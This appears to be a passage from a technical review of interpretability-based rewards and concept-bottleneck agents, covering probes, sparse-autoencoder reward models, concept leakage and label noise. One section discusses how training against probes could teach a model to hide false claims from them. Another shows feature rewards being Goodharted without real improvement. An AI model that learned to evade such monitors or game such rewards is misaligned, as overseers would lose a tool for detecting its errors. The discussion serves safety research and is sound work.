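The probes also outperformed Gemma's written judgement of its own work. When the original model wrote 256 responses to each claim and the probes chose among them, the chosen responses fixed or retracted 34% of the correctly flagged errors. When Gemma instead rated its responses from 1 to 10, the figure was 22%. Gemma's activity evidently contained information about its errors that its ratings didn't reflect.

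The main attraction of probes is their lower cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that having Gemini search the web instead would have cost at least $344,000. The $3,800 excludes labelling the probes' training data, which would cost very roughly $58,000 at the same price per search, although later training runs could reuse the labels.

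### A reward model with names added afterwards

The concepts can also come from the network, with names added only at the end. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM this way. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activity as a few active features, on ordinary text processed by a Llama 3 model. The reward for an answer is then a weighted sum of the feature values:

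$$r=\sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here z_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its weight. Delfosse and colleagues used a similar formula to reward Atari agents, but an expert chose the concepts and set the weights. SARM learns its weights from roughly 80,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better, so nobody has to rate helpfulness or safety separately. Training adjusts the weights, along with the layers of the language model below the autoencoder, so that the marked answers score higher. It uses the same probability formula as the softness rankings in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*.

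After training, GPT-4o generated a description of each feature from the passages that activated it. It described one feature with a positive weight as calculations and programming, and one with a negative weight as derogatory or offensive content. These descriptions are plausible but imprecise. The examples for the offensive feature include a mild joke about sausages, and those for a feature described as ethical considerations include a stock line inviting further questions. Raising the weight of "ethical considerations" might therefore partly reward polite endings.

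Zhang and colleagues tested whether editing a weight has the intended effect. They found the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while rewards for other answers hardly changed. This is good evidence of control over the reward model, although they picked the feature by its statistical link to safety, not by its name.

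The features did not make the reward model less accurate. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, and the best of the other models in the comparison scored 72.5. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained autoencoder. In these experiments, SARM scored existing answers and wasn't used to train a policy, so the results can't show whether the features would keep their meaning once a language model learned to produce whatever activates them.

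### Giving credit to single tokens

When a language model solves a maths problem, a program can check the final answer but not each step. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes several solutions to the same question, and every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If three of eight solutions are correct, every token in those three gets an advantage of about 1.3, and every token in the other five gets about −0.8, including the tokens in any correct steps before the mistake.

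SAEPO, a method from November 2026, uses features to divide the credit more finely. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, start with a sparse autoencoder trained in advance and kept frozen. For each token, they compare its active features with those of tokens in the other solutions to the same question. Let s⁺ be its average similarity to the correct solutions and s⁻ its average similarity to the incorrect ones. Its score is

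$$S=\rho\,(s^+-s^-)$$

where ρ is twice the size of the smaller group divided by the total number of solutions. This makes the score count for less when nearly all the solutions are right or nearly all are wrong. With three correct solutions out of eight, ρ is 0.75, so a token with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.075. The method rescales the scores across the batch and adds them to the ordinary advantage:

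$$A_{\text{token}}=A_{\text{solution}}+\alpha\hat S$$

Here Ŝ is the rescaled score, and α sets its weight. If α is 0.5 and Ŝ is 2, a token in a wrong solution can have an advantage of −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2. Training then makes that token slightly more likely even though the solution failed.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three models and two training algorithms, GRPO and the related GSPO. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests.

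| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAEPO | GSPO | GSPO with SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6% | 38.7% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 50.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

Average accuracy on two programming tests also rose in all six comparisons. The consistency across models is more convincing than any one result, because some of the gains are small. One of the maths tests has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer on it raises the average by almost 0.6 points.

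SAEPO doesn't need names for its features. They were named only in a later analysis, where high-scoring features had names such as "geometric measurement" and low-scoring ones had names such as "discourse markers". SAEPO therefore shows that features can help with training, but it gives an expert no direct way to control what the model learns. At least in the smallest model, sparse features worked better than raw activity. GRPO reached 38.7% when the researchers compared features and 36.5% when they compared raw activity.

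It is less clear whether the scores measure good reasoning. Tokens such as "volume" and "pyramid" can get credit in a wrong solution because they fit the topic, while words like "if" and "so" tend to lose credit even though they are necessary for an argument. Zhao and colleagues checked this by having another model change single steps. On average, the score of the changed tokens fell by 0.58 standard deviations when the model introduced an error (such as 8 × 3 = 25) and rose by 0.16 when it corrected one. So the scores do respond to whether a step is correct, but less to corrections than to errors.

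### Higher feature reward, no better robot

A feature that accompanies success in recorded runs may be useless as a target. The 2026 paper *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested this in simulation with the robot policy Octo-Base. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In a small pilot, some sparse-autoencoder features were linked to a task's outcome. The researchers used these features to score candidate action chunks (short sequences of movements) and had the robot carry out the highest-scoring one.

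The chosen chunks had much higher feature rewards than random ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often:

| How the robot chose its actions | Successes in 4 attempts |
|---|---|
| The policy as normal | 4 |
| The researchers' own sampling procedure | 3 |
| Highest feature reward | 1 |
| Random chunks | 1 |
| Highest reward from random features | 1 |

Four attempts are too few to show that the feature reward did any harm. If it made no difference, a gap at least as large as one success against three, in the same direction, would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The main finding is that a large increase in feature reward brought no visible benefit over choosing at random. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning on these features would do. Training usually optimizes reward much more strongly than choosing among a few candidates does,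 so there is little reason to expect a better result.

### Good reasoning or just a finished answer

Another problem can arise before training on the features, when researchers decide what the features mean. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, which they called "good" and "bad" reasoning. They ran the solutions through Llama-3.1-8B and trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity. The only labels came from the reward, since neither people nor a model labelled individual steps.

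The features that differed most between the two groups separated them clearly, with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are perfectly separate. The score for all 16,384 features together was 0.005. The high score is partly due to selection, since the researchers picked the features that differed most and then measured the separation on the same solutions. Features from a general-purpose autoencoder trained without the reward did not separate the groups.

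The groups also differed in form. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% put the final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and the high-reward solutions were usually much longer. To see how much this mattered, Nagilla and colleagues predicted each solution's group from its length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it had a boxed answer. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random high-reward solution gets a higher score than a random low-reward one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Without using any information from inside the model, predictions from these three facts reached 0.70, though with wide variation between tests, and a simple classifier that counted words and phrases reached about 0.84.

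Much of the difference between "good" and "bad" reasoning was therefore whether the model had produced a complete solution. A training program that rewarded the features might teach a model to finish its answers neatly. SAEPO also contrasts correct and incorrect solutions, so part of its gain could come from rewarding completeness. Its editing test partly addresses this concern, because changing 24 to 25 lowers the score without changing the form of the solution.

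*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by comparing a robot's successful runs with runs that failed because of "state hallucination", then uses those features to change the policy. It reports that this reduces the failures, a more hopeful result than the Octo experiment. But one of its "success" features is strongly active when the robot completes a task and weak in failed runs. A feature that merely registered completion would show the same pattern, because failed runs don't reach completion.

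### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some AI safety researchers think developers should not train on such signals at all. If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects a false claim, the penalty falls when the model makes fewer false claims, but also when it represents them in a way the probe can't detect. The training score looks the same in both cases, and the probe detects fewer false claims in both, so developers could lose a tool for finding problems without noticing. Google (October 2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a signal can become less informative once training penalises it.

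Critics also see value in leaving a model's internal activity out of training, because inspecting that activity afterwards is a more independent check if training hasn't optimised it to look good.

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire accepts that a simple version of the method fails in the way critics describe, but argues that better designs can avoid the problem and that ruling them out early would block useful research. The company has a commercial interest in this position because it offers customers a platform for training models with interpretability tools.

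The frozen copy in the hallucination experiment is one such design. In the longer term, Goodfire plans to choose what a model learns from each example. In the essay's example, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate slang. Automatically named sparse-autoencoder features show that the training update would strengthen both maths and pirate speech, but the developer wants to keep only the maths. Removing the pirate direction from the update doesn't work, because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire says other algorithms can keep only the maths, and describes the aim as "not fighting backprop", meaning that developers should not block what the training data pushes the model to learn. The essay doesn't explain these algorithms in enough detail to judge them.

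Other results support using the frozen copy. As training raised the probes' scores, the grades Gemini gave the model's responses improved too. Without inserted corrections, the share of correctly flagged claims that the model fixed rose from 4% to 17%, and the share it properly retracted rose from 13% to 36%. A model that had only learned to fool the probes would not have improved like this. The responses selected with the reward probes were also equally good when the probes read the trained model's activity instead of the frozen copy's.

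The probe for false claims still works, catching about 61% of them after training compared with 62% before. This is weaker evidence because the reward never depended directly on the probe's score, so training did little to encourage the model to evade it. Freezing the copy prevents the model from altering the copy's activity directly, but the model could still learn to write text that the copy misjudges. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might have this effect.

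Goodfire also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Developers would guide training with probes and features that take little compute, then examine the finished model with slower, more thorough methods. This would preserve some of the independence that critics want, but Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how networks store information, so a model that learned to hide something from one tool could also hide it from another. Goodfire calls this and its other proposed solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them to train a leading model.

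## Checking that the agent uses the concepts as named

A concept predictor can have perfect concept accuracy and still mislead the person who reads its output, because accuracy only measures whether each value falls on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. The action selector receives the exact value, so it can use differences that a reader would ignore.

### How a concept value carries extra information

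In a variant of DoorKey, the door is already open and the agent must bring the key to the green square. The key lies to the agent's left in half the rooms and to its right in the other half, but no concept on the list covers its position. After joint training, g outputs 0.62 for "door open" when the key is on the left and 0.71 when it is on the right. Both values round to "open", so concept accuracy is 100%, but f can learn to turn left below 0.665 and right above it. A person who reads the values can't tell how the agent locates the key. If an expert overwrites the value with 1, which is correct, the agent turns right even when the key is on its left.

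This is leakage: a concept's numerical value carries information beyond what its name says. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as what the exact values ĉ reveal about the answer y beyond the yes-or-no values c:

$$I_{\text{leakage}}=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

H is the remaining uncertainty, measured here in bits. In the example, y is the correct turn. Someone who knows only that the door is open has 1 bit of uncertainty, because the two possible turns are equally likely. Knowing the exact number removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit.

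The concept loss pushes both values towards 1, but the push may be too weak if the difference between them helps the agent find the key. With λ = 0.1, outputs of 0.62 and 0.71 add only about 0.05 and 0.03 to the loss.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers first documented the problem in classifiers. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* describes models for grading knee x-rays whose middle layer held just one of the ten clinical concepts. For one of these concepts, a model given the correct value had a grading error of 0.80. A model trained to predict the concept and the grade together from the x-ray had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 for joint training with all ten concepts. Its predicted value must have carried much more information about the grade than the concept itself. When the concept predictor was trained first, without the grades, the error was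 0.75.

Training the two halves in turn therefore helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a predictor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two probabilities. Both concepts were always false for these digits, so the second network's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The probability of "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a four, so it contains information about the digit's shape. LICORICE also freezes g while f learns from reward. Reward therefore can't train g to leak information, but f can still use any extra information in g's probabilities.

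An incomplete concept list makes leakage worse. In another of their tests, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only two of them. Using only the correct values of those two, the best possible AUC is 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its values for the two labelled concepts also contained information about the third number.

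Ordinary accuracy scores can fail to show whether a model uses the concepts as named. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on both concepts and task. In one pair, trained on images of simple shapes, they replaced all the predicted concepts with correct ones. The model with λ = 0.1 then did as well as a reference model trained on correct concepts, while the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 was 67 percentage points lower. Grupen and colleagues also used 0.01 as the lowest λ for their game-playing agents.

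They propose a score for each concept that compares the predicted value ĉ_i with the correct value c_i:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

I is the information that one quantity gives about another. In the DoorKey example, the score is 1 because the predicted value of "door open" gives all the information about which way to turn, while the correct value gives none. A similar score measures how much information concepts give about each other. Across eight datasets, the first score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when given the correct concept values. Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it.

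*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also tests for leakage by retraining a model with the concept labels shuffled among the training images, so that the labels no longer match the images. If the model still classifies well, its concept layer must be carrying information that didn't come from the labels. Label-free bottleneck models, a common type that needs no human concept labels, leaked strongly in the paper's tests.

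For reinforcement learning, there is less evidence, and most of it is indirect. Agents usually responded sensibly when Zabounidis and colleagues overwrote their concepts, but Parisini and colleagues warn that good results from correcting concepts don't rule out leakage. Tag agents with a strict bottleneck won far fewer games without the direction and distance concepts, so they had apparently not learned to pass much of this information through their other three concepts, although joint training would have allowed it. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, still treats leakage as an open question for agents whose concepts depend on one another.

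### Whether all leakage is bad

The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before f receives it. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, this makes corrections more reliable but works less well for concepts with several options. Rounding can also reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that rounded models started with much lower accuracy than its own and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected. Its method instead adds a penalty that limits how much information the concept layer carries. Rounded values can still carry information beyond the named concepts. Twelve of them have 4,096 possible combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image.

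*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. In one experiment, bird classifiers had labels for only 22 concepts. A model that could also pass on 500 unnamed values identified 73% of the birds, and a model designed not to leak identified 48%. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well.

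The leaky model also responded well to corrections, but only after training with an extra loss. This loss penalises wrong answers the model gives after a program has replaced all its predicted concepts with correct ones, which trains the final layer to use the named values. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the leaky model and in the model without leakage. On average, 4.3 of the five matched with the extra loss, and only 2.0 without it.

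This argument is good on control but weaker on transparency. The 25-point gain in accuracy came from information that the 22 named concepts don't describe, so a person still can't tell from them why the leaky model is right more often. The model without leakage makes more mistakes, but its answers follow from values that people can see. Control isn't guaranteed either. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information fills gaps in the concept list and each concept's own information stays in the part that a correction overwrites. The extra loss encourages the second condition only indirectly. When an expert corrects one concept and leaves the rest, the model is also in a different situation from the one that loss trains it for.

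*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage about the task when concepts are missing, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. For an agent, the sensible first response to leakage is to look for a missing concept. In the DoorKey example, adding "the key is on the left" to the list of concepts would remove the need to encode that fact in "door open".

### Testing concept error and rounding

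The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first measures concept error on states that the current policy visits, since an agent that has improved may reach situations its annotators never saw. An expert labels a random sample of these states and compares the labels with g's output. The agent fails if the error is well above its level in training, or if g misses most cases of a rare concept. Even with no errors in 100 states, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or three wrong values per concept in a run of 100 steps.

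Next, the tester rounds the concept values and runs the agent again without retraining it. A large drop in reward means f depended on the exact numbers. With rounded values, the DoorKey agent above would turn right in every room and miss the key whenever it was on the left.

A drop can also have causes other than leakage. The action selector f may never have received exact zeros and ones, or the unrounded values may have reflected real uncertainty, such as 0.5 for a door hidden from view. Retraining f on rounded values, with g frozen, helps to separate these explanations. If the reward recovers, f probably just needed training on the new inputs. If it doesn't, the tester should look at the states where the agent now fails. Failures in front of a clearly visible open door point to leakage, while failures where the door is hidden suggest that the information about uncertainty was useful.

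### Swapping values and separating concepts

The third test changes one concept value at a time and compares the agent's action with a prediction written down beforehand. If the agent at the locked door still tries to open it after "carrying the key" changes to 0, f either ignores the concept or gets the same information elsewhere. If changing "door open" makes the agent turn towards the key, the value means something other than its name. Pravetz had no such predictions to check when swapping the Go agent's unnamed clusters. Testers should avoid impossible combinations, such as an agent that faces the door and the opposite wall at once, because a strange response to one proves little.

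Two concepts that always occur together in training need a different test. Gupta and Narayanan describe a set of pictures in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. A TCAV test can give colour a high score even if the classifier uses only the direction of the lines. The solution is to create pictures that differ in only one property, then measure how much the output changes.

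In standard DoorKey, the agent can open the door only with the key, so it is normally carrying the key whenever the door is open. A tester can separate these conditions by starting the agent without the key in a room with an open door. If g outputs "carrying the key", it has learned to detect the open door instead. If g is correct but the agent still goes to fetch the key, the fault is in f, which has learned a fixed order of steps.

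The way people label data can cause this problem. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) examined chest x-rays in which all images in the same class had the same concept labels. The model used nearly the same parts of the image to predict every concept. An annotator who applies one set of labels to a whole stage of an agent's run risks the same result.

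Changing the environment is a better test of whether "door open" depends on the door than inspecting importance maps. The bird classifiers' maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the researchers suspected that such maps might be unsuitable for concepts. In Pong, the maps looked fine although the agent relied on the wrong paddle. If changing the environment reveals a problem, *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) offers a possible repair for image models. People mark where each property appears in training images, and training suppresses evidence for the concept outside the marked area. Because marking is laborious, the method is designed to work when only a small subset of the images is marked.

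### Measuring what passes through a residual path

If an agent has a residual path, f may take most of its information from that path and use the concepts very little. Correcting the concepts is a poor test for this, because *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) found that classifiers with leakage in the residual path still improved when their concepts were corrected.

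Setting the concepts to deliberately wrong values is more revealing. If the concept list is complete, a classifier that receives wrong concepts should do little better than chance, and any accuracy above that must come from the residual path. For an agent, the baseline is a random policy's score. If random play reaches the green square in 5% of runs and the agent still reaches it in 80% with every concept wrong, the agent hardly needs its concepts. An agent that does rely on them may score below random play, because the wrong values will steer it towards the wrong actions.

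The reverse test keeps the concepts and replaces the residual values with those from another state. Performance should barely change if the list of concepts is complete, but should drop somewhat if it is not. The size of the drop shows how much of the agent's behaviour the concepts leave unexplained. Zabounidis and colleagues suspected that larger residual paths make an agent harder to interpret, and running both tests with residual paths of several sizes would show whether that is true.

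### Whether people understand the agent better

An agent can pass all these tests and still be hard for people to follow. Das and colleagues ran two of the larger user studies on concept explanations in reinforcement learning, using State2Explanation. Participants, who were beginners recruited online, played three scored games, watched an expert player with one type of explanation or none, and then played three more. The expert was a trained agent, but participants weren't told this. The Connect 4 study had 75 participants and the Lunar Lander study had 105, with 15 in each group. The table shows the average change in score, on a different scale for each game.

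| Explanation | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The action only | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The action and its estimated value | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts chosen by State2Explanation | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Correct concepts | +0.26 | not tested |
| Concepts, filtered | not tested | +0.03 |
| Concepts, grouped | not tested | +0.10 |
| Concepts, filtered and grouped | not tested | +0.16 |

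In Connect 4, participants improved significantly more with State2Explanation's concepts than in any of the three conditions without concepts. In Lunar Lander, plain concept explanations didn't help. The lander acts many times a second, and explanations such as "decreases lander speed" applied at almost every step. Filtering removed concepts that didn't matter at that moment, and grouping merged repeated advice into a single instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps. With both changes, participants improved significantly more than with no explanation or with plain concepts. The list of concepts stayed the same, so how an explanation presents concepts can matter as much as which ones it uses.

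Better play shows that people learned something about the game, but a strategy guide might have taught them just as much, and it doesn't show that they understood the agent. State2Explanation produces its explanations without using the inner workings of the agent's network, so the explanation would be the same if the agent had chosen the move for a bad reason. The Connect 4 score also used the concept rewards from the agent's training, which favour the kinds of move the explanations described, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more wins.

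People's own impressions are even less reliable. Participants in every group tended to agree that their play had improved, including those whose scores hadn't. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask which explanation people prefer. In *Bridging the Gap* (2020), 19 of 20 participants preferred explanations of a failed action that named the missing concept over ones that only showed the state in which the action failed. For explanations of an action's cost, 14 of 20 chose the version with concepts.

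In *Learning to Explain*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people about an Atari agent that highlights named objects on the screen. Over 70% preferred its explanations to those of three other methods, and the highlighted objects closely matched those that participants considered important. But a close match is expected, because the agent had been trained to match human annotations of what matters. In Pong, the annotated objects included the opponent's paddle, the same misleading cue that Delfosse and colleagues had to remove, so an explanation can match people's expectations without revealing a fault.

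A more direct measure is whether people can predict what the agent will do, which researchers call simulatability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no agreed way to measure interpretability and that studies with people are expensive. It uses automatic substitutes for such studies and finds that no single type of policy best balances readability and performance across tasks. A decision tree over concepts may therefore be easy to follow in one game but not in another.

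*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a strategy game. Some saw importance maps, some saw bars showing the types of reward the agent expected, some saw both, and some saw no explanation. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw no explanation. The study didn't test concept explanations, but they could also fail to improve understanding, and a study of which explanations people prefer wouldn't detect that.

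Other studies use designs that would suit concept-based agents. In *RACCER* (2023), participants see ten game states with the agent's actions, then predict its actions in ten new states without explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people try to identify what caused an agent's failures. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an agent's actions from a readable version of its policy and rate their trust in it on a five-point scale. Trust ratings alone can't show whether people rely on an agent appropriately. Someone who accepts all 100 decisions of an agent that is right 80 times may report high trust but has accepted 20 wrong ones.

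According to the dissertation on sudden environmental change, the most pressing next step in this area is to study how useful concept bottlenecks are to people. One such study could use the two Pong agents, the original that follows the opponent's paddle and the repaired one. Participants would see recordings with concept values, importance maps or no explanation, and predict how each agent will play once the opponent is invisible. They could then choose, for each point, whether to let the agent play or take over. The experiment would measure how well participants predict the agents' behaviour and find faults, and how much they rely on the agents, using a fault the researchers already know about.

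## When the experts' concepts are mistaken or biased

An agent can use every concept exactly as named and still act badly if the experts listed the wrong concepts or labelled them incorrectly. Five faults can cause this, and each produces different signs in training.

| Fault | Example in DoorKey | What it looks like in training |
|---|---|---|
| A needed concept is missing | Nothing on the list covers the key's position | Reward levels off early, even with correct concept values |
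| A concept is irrelevant or misleading | Wall colour happens to match the door's position | Good reward in the training rooms, poor reward in altered ones |
| Labels are randomly wrong | The annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button | Concept error is high in many kinds of states |
| Labels are wrong more often in some situations | Annotators miss open doors at the edge of the image | Average concept error looks fine, but failures cluster |
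| Experts disagree about the meaning | One expert counts an unlocked but shut door as "open" | Predictions change with the annotator |

### Missing and inaccurate concepts

The CartPole results of Raman and colleagues show how much the first of these faults can limit an agent's reward. An agent with only two yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most four situations, and its reward never got above 38 out of 100.

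Reward levelled off at 43 with predictors that were 85% accurate, compared with 77 for three concepts at 95%. If errors are independent, all three concepts are predicted correctly in 61% of states at 85% accuracy and in 86% of states at 95%. The accuracy an agent needs depends on the task. Predictors that were 95% accurate were enough for a reward of 93 in MiniGrid, but not for good results in Pong or the glucose simulation.

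Where the errors fall also matters. Raman and colleagues prove that an adversary who can flip a small share of each concept's values can defeat any set of concepts. The adversary picks the two states with the largest Q-distance, which are the ones the agent most needs to tell apart, and in one of them flips every concept that distinguishes it from the other. The agent then receives identical values in both states and has to treat them alike. The attack needs only one flipped state per concept, so it works even when the predictor is right in 999 of 1,000 states.

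In DoorKey, the predictor might be wrong about "door open" only when the agent stands right in front of the door. Its accuracy would be high overall, but the agent would never get through the door.

This lemma shows that, in the worst case, the abstraction error can reach its maximum, which makes the bound on lost reward useless. An agent that rarely visits those two states may still do well. Random errors are also less harmful than consistent ones, because a value that is wrong at one step may be right at the next. A trained predictor's errors fall between the two, since it tends to repeat a mistake in similar states.

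### Concepts that distract or mislead

An irrelevant concept does harm even if its labels are perfect. Delfosse and colleagues point out that too many irrelevant concepts make the decision tree harder to read and make learning harder, because the agent can fit noise in unimportant states. Relevance depends on the game. Colour doesn't matter in *Pong*, but in *MsPacman* it distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones. Relevance can also change during training if later stages of a task bring new demands, so an expert who deletes a concept early may have to restore it.

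Misleading concepts are harder to notice because the agent scores well with them. For example, the opponent's paddle in Pong was correctly labelled and strongly related to success, and most people would have included it in the list of concepts.

### Random labelling errors

The best measurements of the effects of labelling errors come from image classification, not reinforcement learning. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped a random share of the concept labels for the bird photographs and trained a bottleneck model with the altered labels.

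| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4% | 53.1% |

The classifier became useless even though average concept accuracy fell by only 11 points. With 20% of labels flipped, the model was still 99% accurate on most concepts, but only 66% accurate on the worst-affected 23% or so. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the classifier's answer were all in this worst-affected group.

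Park and colleagues suspect that rare concepts suffer because false examples created by random flips outnumber the few real ones. Suppose a concept holds in 50 of 1,000 images and 20% of labels flip. Then 40 real examples are still labelled "yes", but so are 190 of the other 950 images, so only 17% of the "yes" labels are correct. "Door open" would have this problem early in an agent's training. Human annotators probably make fewer false alarms than this on rare concepts, so the experiment may overstate the damage from ordinary carelessness. The damage also depends on the task. With 30% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by 51 points on birds but by only 9 on a set of animal photographs with 50 classes.

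Noisy labels also make corrections less effective, as the last column of the table shows. The final layer has learned from incorrect concept values, so correct values no longer lead reliably to the right answer. Models trained on clean labels could tolerate a few mistaken corrections, but those trained on noisy labels lost much more accuracy.

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, tried a more realistic pattern of errors. They flipped more labels where the original annotators had been less confident, from 10% of the most confident labels to 40% of the least confident. Species accuracy barely changed, falling from 75.3% to 73.3%, so someone who watched only that score would have missed the damage to the concept predictions, whose AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.876. They trained both halves of the model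 together, so leakage may have made up for the bad labels.

They also propose a different training loss. For each concept, the program draws a value from the predictor's own probabilities and updates the predictor only if the draw differs from the label. This raised species accuracy to 79.3% and AUC to 0.913 on the same noisy labels. Their proof that the method resists noise is less convincing than these results, because it relies on the updates being smaller overall, and the method doesn't single out wrong labels. If the predictor gives a wrong label a probability of 10%, the size of the update falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and if it gives a correct label 90%, the update falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

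Even the "clean" labels in these experiments contain many errors. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the standard bird labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on 84% when annotators were certain. Some mismatches come from annotators' mistakes, some from body parts that the photograph doesn't show, and others from the majority vote that produced the standard labels. If most photographs of a species show a brightly coloured male, the vote also labels the duller females "bright".

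The same audit shows how incomplete the concepts are. Classifiers given only each photograph's annotations identified at most 37.5% of the birds correctly, while bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. Noise in the annotations may explain some of the difference, but the bottleneck models evidently use information that the concept labels don't contain.

An agent that learns from reward is partly protected against bad advice if it can overrule that advice. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, trained agents to play the arcade game *Frogger* with a simulated teacher whose feedback was wrong 60% or 80% of the time. The program multiplied the action probabilities suggested by the advice by those the agent had learned from reward, so strong experience could outweigh poor advice. These agents learned faster than one without a teacher.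 The three-page paper doesn't explain how advice that is usually wrong could help, so the result needs repeating. The advice was also about actions rather than concepts, and a strict bottleneck agent can't overrule a wrong concept value in this way because it has no other information about the state.

### Errors that fall mainly on one group

Suppose experts label 1,000 patients as "high risk" or not. Group A has 800 patients, and 5% of their labels are wrong. Group B has 200 patients, and 25% of theirs are wrong. That makes 40 + 50 = 90 wrong labels, so overall accuracy is 91%, even though accuracy for group B is only 75%.

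The amount of harm depends on the kind of error. Suppose 40% of each group is really at high risk, and the experts' only errors are labelling high-risk patients as low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 95% | 75% |
| Patients really at high risk | 320 | 80 |
| Patients labelled high risk | 280 | 30 |
| High-risk patients missed | 40 (12.5%) | 50 (62.5%) |

A concept predictor can learn this pattern if anything in its input differs between the groups. Suppose it reproduces the labels exactly, and the action selector f must choose between close monitoring and routine care using only this concept. Monitoring carries a penalty of 1 and prevents deterioration. Under routine care, a high-risk patient has a 50% chance of deteriorating, which carries a penalty of 10, so the expected penalty is 5.

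The agent learns from accurate rewards, and it correctly monitors everyone labelled high risk. Among the 690 patients labelled low risk, 90 are really at high risk, so routine care costs an average of 90 × 5/690 = 0.65 per patient. This is less than the cost of monitoring, so f learns to give all of them routine care. That is the right choice for group A, where routine care costs an average of 0.38. In group B it costs 50 × 5/170 = 1.47, so monitoring everyone would be better. But f isn't given a patient's group, and group A dominates the average. About 20 patients in group A deteriorate (2.5%), compared with 25 in group B (12.5%).

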